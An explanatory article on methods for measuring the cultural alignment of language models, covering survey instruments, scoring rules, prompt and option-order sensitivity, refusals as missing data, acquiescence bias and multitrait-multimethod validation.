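# Measuring the cultural alignment of language models with several methods instead of one questionnaire

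## What cultural alignment means and how questionnaires measure it

Cultural alignment is the degree to which the values a language model expresses, or the way it acts, match those of a particular human population. A language model is a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of existing text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Hundreds of millions of people use them daily to draft messages, look things up and ask for advice, and the responses carry assumptions about what is polite, fair, shameful or private. Researchers want to know whose assumptions these are, since much of the training text is in English and many of the best-known developers are American.

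In this research, a value is roughly something that people find important in life or consider right or wrong. Researchers nearly always treat each country as one culture, although people within a country differ a good deal. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which compares ten models in eleven languages, calls this a gross simplification but adopts it because the surveys it draws on do the same.

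The usual way to measure cultural alignment is to give the model a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with those of survey respondents. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) cites five earlier studies that did so.

### Default orientation, steered answers and knowledge

Studies often conflate a model's default orientation, its steered answers, and its knowledge of a culture. The default orientation is the set of values the model expresses when the prompt names no culture or persona. A steered answer is one the model gives when instructed to respond as a member of a named culture. Knowledge of a culture is the ability to report accurately what its members think, regardless of the values in the model's own answers.

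Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can change its answers without making them accurate. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic asked one of the company's models whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no country named, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and mostly favoured "depends on the situation". When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9% and "morally acceptable" got 0.5%. Among actual Russian respondents, only about 31% had chosen "morally unacceptable", the same share as among Americans, and 42.1% had chosen "morally acceptable". The model had greatly exaggerated Russian disapproval. Across the whole question set, naming a country did bring the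 model's answers closer to that country's, so an average would have hidden this case.

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) told each model to answer as a particular survey respondent, with that person's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They used the similarity between the model's answers and the respondent's as a proxy for the model's knowledge of the culture, but a low score could also mean that the model plays roles badly. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) test knowledge more directly. They asked the model to estimate what share of a country's adults would pick each option, without giving it a role to play.

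The wording of the instruction varies between studies, and it matters. "How would someone from Russia answer" calls for a prediction about other people, while "you are an average human being born in Thailand" assigns the model a role. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) concludes that this framing is a core methodological choice. That seems right, because two studies that both report "alignment with Thailand" may have measured different abilities.

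### The human surveys

The World Values Survey has collected answers from national samples in waves since the early 1980s. The seventh wave, which began in 2017, has about 260 questions on topics including religion, family, politics and trust; 1,200 people answered it in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the traditional–secular axis measures how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society, and the survival–self-expression axis measures how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Daryani and colleagues describe the axes more broadly.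 They add obedience to authority and traditional family norms to the traditional pole, and they contrast concern with economic and physical security at the survival pole with tolerance, gender equality and political participation at the self-expression pole.

Geert Hofstede, whose 1980 study of IBM employees made national culture a matter of a few numbers, left a shorter instrument. (An instrument, throughout, is one complete procedure for measuring something: items, answer format and scoring rule.) Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 content items, each with a five-point scale. Four items go to each of six dimensions: individualism, power distance (acceptance of unequal power), masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The score for a dimension is a weighted sum of national averages. For individualism, leaving out a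 constant, it comes to

35 × (job security − time for personal life) + 35 × (a respected job − interesting work)

where each term is a country's mean rating and 1 stands for "of utmost importance". A country whose people put free time and interesting work ahead of security and status thus scores as more individualist.

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page for researchers restricts the questionnaire to comparing matched samples from two or more societies, alike in everything but culture. It is not for scoring an individual or a single group. A single language model is hardly a matched sample, yet researchers often use Hofstede's dimensions to assess models. For instance, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on these dimensions and compares Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the United States, China and Arab countries.

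The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from the values of individuals. His theory names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones far apart, so someone who prizes tradition tends to care less about hedonism. Each item in his Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in concrete terms, for example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the questionnaire's versions. The 21-item version takes most people two to five minutes, but answers to items meant for the same value are only loosely related (an average of 0.57 on Cronbach's alpha, a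 statistic that approaches 1 as answers to a scale's items rise and fall together). The newest version has 57 items and reaches 0.77.

Unlike these, GlobalOpinionQA was assembled by Durmus and colleagues to test language models. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, along with the answers people gave in each country. They chose multiple choice partly because it can be scored objectively.

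### From a survey question to a score

In the World Values Survey, respondents rate how important God is in their lives from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). To give a model this question, researchers usually add two instructions to the human wording. The first sets a role, for example "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". The second tells the model to reply with a number from the scale and give no reasons. A program then reads the number from the reply. If the model adds an explanation, someone has to extract the number, and if it declines to answer, there is no number to record for that item.

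Next comes the comparison with people. The simplest rule is the match score, which is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer equals the human one. AlKhamissi and colleagues call it the hard metric. It treats a near miss and a wild miss alike, so they also use a soft metric that gives partial credit on ordered scales:

partial-credit score = 1 − |model's answer − human answer| ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

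Where the options have no order, or where the person said "don't know", the soft metric falls back on the plain match.

Suppose three respondents answer 4, 7 and 10 to the question about God. A model that answers 4 matches one of the three. Its distances from their answers are 0, 3 and 6 on a scale with a range of 10 − 1 = 9, so its partial credits are 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which average 0.67. The table adds a model that answers 7 and also compares each model with the national mean, which is 7, instead of with individuals.

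| Model's answer | Match score | Partial credit, against each person | Partial credit, against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The match score cannot distinguish between the two models. The model that answers 7 gets a perfect score because it matches the mean, even though two of the three people gave answers a third of the scale away from 7.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. When AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' answers with those of Egyptian respondents, GPT-3.5 scored 48.6% and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, scored 47.8% with partial credit. Counting only exact matches, AceGPT scored higher, at 29.7% to GPT-3.5's 26.0%. Under both rules, all four models they tested, now several generations old, were closer to American respondents than to Egyptian ones, except that AceGPT had slightly more exact matches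 with Egyptians.

A single number from the model also doesn't show how opinion is spread across a population. Durmus and colleagues therefore recorded the probability the model gave to every option and compared it with the share of people in each country who chose that option. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model was far more one-sided than any country. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose that answer.

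### GPT models on the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) is the standard example of the whole method. The researchers put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and qualities to encourage in children. They repeated each question with ten wordings of the role sentence ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on) and averaged the results, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn too early.

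To turn the ten answers into a point on the map, the researchers first ran a principal component analysis on the human data, which finds the few weighted combinations of answers along which people differ most. The top two combinations are the map's axes. The researchers then standardised the models' answers using the human means and spreads, applied the same weights, and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each of 107 countries and territories. The two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers to these ten questions, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents.

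All five models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, well towards self-expression. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models differed more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues could not say whether the English prompts, the training text or the developers' own values caused the pattern. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, replicated the broad location with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, although only ten models gave enough answers to be placed.

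The meaning of the location is somewhat uncertain. Tao and colleagues treated answers to the "average human being" prompt as the default. A well-informed respondent who took that prompt literally would aim for the middle of the world's opinions, and Finland is not in the middle. The result might therefore reflect the model's own leaning, a poor idea of the average human, or both.

They then repeated everything with a country in the role sentence. For GPT-4o, the average distance to the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the answers improved for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The model's answers were closest to those of Finns when the prompt didn't mention Finland, and they overshot or missed when it was told to be a Finn. The default result would therefore have been very misleading as evidence that GPT-4o "understands"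 Finland.

Newer models estimate a named country's answers fairly well. Daryani and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 countries, using a differently scaled version of the map on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. With no country named, the models' estimates fell 0.49 to 0.62 units from the true positions. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40). All the models except Gemini still placed countries too far towards self-expression. This tilt is much weaker than in the older default results, but the models had different tasks in the two studies and the distances are not comparable.

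### Reliability, validity and the other kinds of instrument

An instrument is reliable if repeated or slightly reworded measurements give the same result. It is valid if it measures its construct, meaning the thing it claims to measure, such as respect for authority. A school that graded children's reading by their shoe size would have a highly reliable measure, because each child's feet would measure the same every time. The grades would even correlate with reading ability, since older children have bigger feet and read better, but they still wouldn't measure reading. Nguyen and Ahmad give the standard view that an instrument must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone does not make it valid.

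Questionnaires can measure culture poorly even in the people they were written for. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three of Hofstede's 2013 scales to 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Researchers commonly want a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a scale's items are, above 0.70. At the country level, alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance, whose four items were negatively correlated on average. The resulting country scores correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.28) with those published by Hofstede's organisation. Restricting the sample to young female students, to make the countries more comparable, barely helped. Anyone who scores a language model on these scales inherits these problems, in addition to any that are specific to models.

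Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to value surveys have been shown to correlate with their behaviour, which is a large part of why people trust the surveys. A language model's ability to answer the same questions doesn't establish that correlation for the model, and they warn against assuming that its answers predict its behaviour in everyday use. Durmus and colleagues likewise say that these surveys have limited construct validity when given to language models, since nobody designed them for that purpose.

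Researchers measure a model's values with questionnaires, open-ended probes and behavioural tests. A questionnaire consists of closed-ended items, which offer fixed options or a rating scale. It mostly collects self-report, which is what the model says about its values when asked directly. An open-ended probe lets the model reply in its own words, and people or another model score the reply. A behavioural test requires the model to choose, advise or act, and researchers infer its values from what it does. To measure respect for authority, for example, a questionnaire might ask whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, while an open-ended probe might ask what a junior employee owes a manager who is wrong. A behavioural test might put the model in charge of an office inbox and have the manager send it a dubious order.

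Combining rating scales, essays and choices between two actions helps because each format brings its own errors. A model may favour the middle of a rating scale, an option that an essay doesn't offer. Whoever scores the essay may misread it, which is less of a risk with a choice between two actions because there is less to interpret. If a model looks deferential in all three formats, the format of the questions is a less likely explanation, provided that the three produce different errors.

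## How much of a questionnaire score comes from the questionnaire

To survey a language model, a researcher has to choose how to word the sentence that assigns the model a role, how many answer options to offer and in what order, whether to include a neutral option, how many times to ask each question, and how to convert the replies into numbers. These choices have nothing to do with culture, so if changing one of them shifts a model's score by as much as the difference between two countries' scores, part of the model's score comes from the questionnaire.

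### Sampling and reasoning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives "3" a 40% chance and "4" a 35% chance, it looks certain of "3" under greedy decoding but undecided under sampling, which returns "4" almost as often.

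Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four models with seven to nine billion parameters (small by current standards). The models either replied with only a number or wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows the mean squared difference between each model's answers and the American averages, with every answer rescaled from 0 to 1. For comparison, the same measure is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

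| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

When Mistral reasoned first, its sampled answers were about as close to the American averages as one Western country's averages are to another's, but its greedy answers were almost three times as far from the American averages as Germany's are from Iran's. The ranking of the models also changed with the answer format. Under greedy decoding, Qwen was the closest of the four to Americans when it gave only a number and the furthest when it reasoned first.

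Libovický recommends reasoning prompts and at least 100 sampled answers per question, because the score stabilized only at about that number. Most earlier studies sampled between one and ten. The evidence in the table is stronger for sampling than for reasoning. Sampling reduced the distance in all eight comparisons, while reasoning doubled it for EuroLLM's sampled answers. Part of the gain from sampling is probably arithmetical, because an average of many answers can fall between two whole numbers, like a national average, while a single answer has to be a whole number.

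### Wording

Small changes in the prompt often change the answer, though usually not by much. An early test, *The Generation Gap* (2024), used eight versions of the prompt and got inconsistent answers on 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions. But on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it.

Small changes can still add up when a researcher combines ten answers into a position on the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question with 30 different prompts, using ten role sentences in each of three tones. The neutral tone was the same as in Tao and colleagues' study. The friendly tone added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative tone included instructions to be direct and decisive. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between many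 countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved models towards self-expression and secular values, so a researcher using only a friendly prompt would have found the models more "Western" than one using a neutral prompt.

A model's answers to a question can vary from prompt to prompt even when the question looks reliable across the whole group of models. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its answer to the first prompt on only 4 of the other 29. The standard deviation across all 30 prompts was 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. The first answer may have been unusual, but a researcher who used only the first prompt would have had no other answer to record.

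### The order of the options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, none of which is a current model. They listed the options in one order, for example from "very important" to "not at all important", and then in reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with the option's number or its full text. All five models changed some of their answers.

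They compared these shifts with the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers to the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shifts were often larger. Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model's average answer moves by 0.114 if it shifts one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions. This modest change in a model's answers is large compared with the differences between countries because national averages lie close together.

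*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a larger effect. Reversing the options moved average answers by about 0.20 on the same kind of scale, and the models favoured later options. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, also found this preference when they gave World Values Survey questions to nine models.

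The direction of the effect varies between models, however. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time on a balanced set of 1,000 four-option questions, while GPT-3.5 preferred C, at 32.3%. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model's score, but presenting each question in both orders and averaging the answers cancels much of the effect.

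### Scale length and the missing neutral option

The number of points on a scale changes the score an answer receives. For a hiring task that accompanied their survey, Khan and colleagues wrote scales with four, five and six points. "Likely" was the third of four options on the shortest scale and the fourth of six on the longest, so when both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, it scores 0.67 on the first and 0.60 on the second. The numbers used to label the points also affect answers, at least for people. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites survey research in which numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 shifted respondents towards the positive end.

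Leaving out a neutral option can have a much larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued people's lives differently by country, placing American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Their questions forced the model to choose one of two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, for every pair of the same 11 countries and in both orders. The model again favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale offered that as the midpoint.

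Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how the question is asked. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two results are compatible. Someone who thinks two applicants are equally good may still favour the one from their home town when forced to pick. "No preference" could also be a safe reply that GPT-4o learned in training and that hides a real leaning. But the forced choice doesn't measure how strong the leaning is, so a ranking of countries built from such choices can make a negligible preference look firm.

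Only some of the items behind the cultural map offer a neutral answer. The question about respect for authority includes "don't mind" as an option. The questions about abortion and homosexuality use scales from 1 to 10, whose midpoint is 5.5, so a model can't give a neutral rating.

### Turning the reply into a number

Researchers can read a model's answer in at least three ways. They can measure the probability of each option's letter immediately after the question, measure the probability of the whole answer ("A. Strongly agree"), or read the text the model writes. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared all three on 206 World Values Survey questions in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. They varied the style of the prompt, the order of the options and the labels (for example, 0, 1, 2, 3 instead of letters).

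None of the three ways of reading the answers gave stable results in mid-sized models. Scoring the whole answer was the steadiest on average, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones with all three. One of the errors was purely technical, because some models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different symbols and put most of the probability on the version with the space. Reading the wrong symbol in these models could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

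Reading the text the model writes avoids that mistake but loses information about less likely answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that with five samples at a common setting, an option the model gives a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model never takes a minority view.

### Refusals are missing data

Models differ greatly in coverage, the share of items that yield an answer the researcher can score. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1-8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, the model adapted for Arabic, gave no usable answer about national pride under any of them. The map needs all ten answers, so neither model has a position on it.

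The models declined to answer some of the most contested questions, which are also the ones that separate countries most clearly, so the gaps aren't random. If a researcher drops these questions and scores the rest, the model's position depends on the topics it answers most readily. Filling the gap with a neutral value is no better. When Nguyen and Ahmad did this for AceGPT's missing answer, purely as an illustration, the model's position was near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby. They don't treat that as a real position, since the made-up answer helped to determine it.

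Partial refusals are harder to notice. On the happiness question, only 6 of the 30 prompts produced a usable answer from AceGPT. Those answers didn't vary with the prompt, so the model looked perfectly reliable.

Researchers sometimes reword a question so that models refuse it less often, but this can make the answers noisier or harder to compare with human answers. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT tended to refuse the original wording. That version was the noisiest of their ten questions. When they went back to "How important is God in your life?", the question became the sixth noisiest. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" in some items to reduce refusals. A model can rate religion as very important in human life without expressing any religious commitment of its own, so its answers are not fully comparable with those of people who heard the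 original question.

### Comparing the noise with the signal

Nguyen and Ahmad combine sampling and wording into one figure for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompts) ÷ spread between models

On the question about the importance of God, the models' average answers had a standard deviation of 1.90. Gemma 2-2B's answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 across repeated runs and 1.52 across prompts, so its ratio is (1.62 + 1.52) ÷ 1.90 = 1.65. For Phi-3 Mini, the ratio is (0.88 + 0.41) ÷ 1.90 = 0.68. When the ratio is above 1, asking the question once can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

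Twelve models and ten questions make 120 pairs, and refusals removed three. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the remaining 117 pairs (42%) and exceeded 2 in 14. The question about respect for authority was among the more stable, with a median ratio of 0.42, and the question about abortion was the least stable, at 1.38. Larger commercial models were not necessarily more stable. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

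The 42% figure depends heavily on what counts as signal, which here is the denominator, the spread among these 12 models rather than among countries. If the models give similar answers, the denominator is small and the ratio is high, even if every model clearly differs from, say, Jordan. Adding one model whose answers are very different would lower every model's ratio without making any answer more reliable. The ratio therefore shows how well a question separates the chosen models, and much less about whether it can separate a model from a country.

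The formula also uses the noise in a single answer, and few careful studies rely on one answer. If errors are independent, averaging over 30 answers divides their spread by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Gemma's ratio on the God question would then fall from 1.65 to about 0.30. The real improvement would be smaller because the prompts resemble one another, and averaging over friendly prompts would not remove the effect of friendliness. Adding the two spreads is also deliberately strict. Treating them as independent errors and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives Gemma a ratio of 1.17 instead of 1.65. The study is good evidence against inferring a model's position from one run with one prompt, but weaker evidence against using averages over many varied prompts.

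### Agreeing with opposite statements

Averaging doesn't help if a model makes the same error every time. A respondent who tends to pick high numbers whatever the question will give consistent but wrong answers. Psychologists detect this habit with reverse-worded items. A questionnaire on neuroticism may include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who prefers high numbers agrees with both.

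Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models. They used 29 scales and tasks from psychology that measure personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the models with large samples of people. On a scale from 1 to 5 with its midpoint at 3, they separate the trait from the bias as follows:

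trait = 3 + (average on normal items − average on reversed items) ÷ 2

bias = (average on normal items + average on reversed items) ÷ 2 − 3

A worrier who answers 5 and 1 has a trait score of 5 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both statements has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire had contained only the first statement, the model would have looked rather anxious.

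Among 20,993 people, average answers to normal and reversed personality items were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be. Among the models, the correlation was positive (+0.61 to +0.81). Models that gave high numbers to a statement also tended to give high numbers to its opposite. From these correlations, Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

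This also undermines Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires. Alpha rises when the answers to a scale's items move together, and a preference for high numbers makes them do so. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models reached an alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a sound scale. On scales with equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items, alpha fell to around zero or below.

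The cause is still in dispute. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is well known in people, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size. But some models lean towards disagreement, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that eagerness to please is the explanation. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also finds that models distinguish normal from reversed statements less sharply than people do. In several of its models, nearly all of the distortion came from the reversed statements, which suggests that the models misread them. However, misread negations can't be the only cause, because leaving out reversed items that contained a negation barely changed Meyer and colleagues' correlations.

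The 81 to 90% figure applies to differences between models. If developers train their models to be similarly agreeable and calm, the models' traits will differ little, and even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. The bias was smaller in the ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, but it was still more than twice that of the average person.

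None of the 29 scales and tasks measures culture, so the percentages don't carry over directly, but the same weakness can affect a cultural questionnaire. On the cultural map's questions about homosexuality and abortion, 10 means "always justifiable", so a preference for high numbers looks like a liberal attitude. Three of the models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B) gave homosexuality a 10 every time they answered. On the question about God, 10 is the most religious answer, so the same preference would push a model in the opposite direction. With so few items, these errors may not cancel. Hofstede's individualism score is less vulnerable because it subtracts one importance rating from another, so rating everything as very important doesn't raise it.

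### Whether one answer predicts another

Khan and colleagues used Hofstede's 24-item questionnaire to test extrapolations such as concluding from a few questions that a model resembles Japan in general. They divided 65 countries among five models and had each model answer as a person from each country assigned to it. They then grouped the countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, grouped them again using only some of the dimensions, and checked how well the groupings agreed.

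With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance. With nearly all of them it was high, because the two groupings then used almost the same data. The scores of real countries showed the same pattern. Power distance is a poor predictor of indulgence in those scores, and little better in the answers of a model that plays a country. The experiment therefore shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a few of Hofstede's dimensions, not a defect peculiar to language models. Each country's answers also came from only one model, so differences between the models may have affected the groupings.

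Libovický compared how answers to different questions are correlated in models and in people. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický had each model complete the questionnaire many times, treated each run as one respondent, and calculated the correlation between every pair of questions. The self-correlation distance measures how far the resulting table of correlations is from the same table for people.

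This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. Mistral's sampled answers after reasoning were the closest to the American averages, yet its distance was 1.62. Its answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's. The procedure may explain part of this, because each run was a single conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers. Even so, a good match on average answers doesn't show that a model reproduces the way opinions combine in a population.

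### Steered answers and national averages

Khan and colleagues tested steering by telling each model to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from one of 15 countries. The average distance between the models' answers and the countries' answers was 6.14 times the average distance between different countries' answers. When software optimised the prompt using examples of human answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. Khan and colleagues infer that people from other countries are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model told to represent it.

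The comparison is unfair to the models because it measures single answers against national averages. Suppose that half of the people in country A choose the lowest option on a question and half choose the highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average is 0.5. In country B, 60% choose the lowest and 40% the highest, for an average of 0.4. The two countries are 0.1 apart, but every citizen of A is 0.5 away from A's average, five times the distance between the countries. By this test, country B represents A better than any of A's own citizens do, and a model that perfectly imitated one of those citizens would fail badly.

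The example is extreme, but Libovický's results suggest that the problem is real. Taking their square roots lets us compare them as distances. The averages of Western countries are then between 0.09 and 0.15 apart per question. When Mistral reasoned before answering, it was 0.43 from the American average under greedy decoding and 0.15 under sampling. Its distance from that average thus went from roughly three times the largest gap between Western countries to about the same as that gap, without any steering.

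The format can't explain the whole ratio, since the better prompt cut it by two thirds. The first prompt may have caused part of the problem. It gave the model the goal of convincing readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer, which rewards a recognisable stereotype over an accurate response. A fairer test would compare models with individual respondents, or ask the models to estimate how many people choose each option. Daryani and colleagues took the second approach with newer models, and naming the country cut the error by more than half. Khan and colleagues' ratios show that one steered answer is a poor estimate of a national average, but they don't show that steering can't work.

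### What replicates

The general Western tendency has replicated well. Under the neutral prompts, the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on average only 0.39 units from the average that Tao and colleagues had found for OpenAI's models, and all ten fell in the self-expressive half of the map. Both studies used the same ten questions in English, so a flaw in those questions could explain part of the agreement.

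Evidence from a different format makes that less likely. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models on behalf of people from ten countries and compared the 840 responses with World Values Survey data. On average, the responses were more individualist than the survey answers from those countries, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. Japan was the only country for which the responses were more collectivist than the survey answers.

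Comparisons between models are also more stable than the scores. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on the two axes of the cultural map by asking them to choose between two courses of action. Changes in role, topic, language and sampling temperature shifted the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

Exact positions are far less reliable. The ten models whose average was so close to the earlier result ranged from 0.88 to 6.05 on the self-expression axis. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o lay 0.20 units from Finland, but the method isn't that precise, because a change of tone alone moved another model 12 times as far.

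## Why several methods can show what one cannot

Asking many questions in many wordings evens out some errors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes errors caused by a particular question, such as confusing phrasing, and errors caused by passing circumstances, such as a tired participant. These differ from question to question, so they partly cancel. A preference for high numbers doesn't cancel like this. Reverse-worded items can expose it, but a researcher has to suspect it before adding them. Measuring the same value without a rating scale can also expose errors that nobody has thought of.

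### Two values measured by three methods

The standard approach to measuring with several methods comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every psychological test as a combination of a trait and a method, because both affect the score. They also saw reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, while agreement between very different methods shows what psychologists call convergent validity.

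Agreement between methods is weak evidence on its own. Three methods might agree only because they all measure something general, such as how capable a model is. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to examine all the correlations together.

Suppose a researcher measures thrift and respect for authority in 60 models with a questionnaire, an open-ended probe and a behavioural test. Each model gets six scores. The table gives invented correlations between these scores across the models. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

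| | Authority, questionnaire | Thrift, questionnaire | Authority, open-ended | Thrift, open-ended | Authority, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift, questionnaire | 0.53 | | | | |
| Authority, open-ended | 0.41 | 0.05 | | | |
| Thrift, open-ended | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.25 | | |
| Authority, behaviour | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.06 | |
| Thrift, behaviour | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The three measures of authority correlate with one another at 0.41, 0.42 and 0.56, and the three measures of thrift at 0.40, 0.39 and 0.54, so the methods converge. Correlations between an authority measure and a thrift measure that use different methods are only 0.03 to 0.06, so the methods also distinguish the two values, which psychologists call discriminant validity.

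Within the questionnaire, however, authority and thrift correlate at 0.53. The two values are almost unrelated when measured by different methods, so nearly all of this correlation must come from the questionnaire itself, perhaps because some models tend to choose high numbers. The effect is smaller in the open-ended probe (0.25) and smallest in the behavioural test (0.15). A researcher who had only the questionnaire might conclude that deferential models are also thrifty. The questionnaire does capture something about authority, since its authority score correlates far better with the other methods' measures of authority than with their measures of thrift. But that score correlates even more strongly with the questionnaire's own thrift score.

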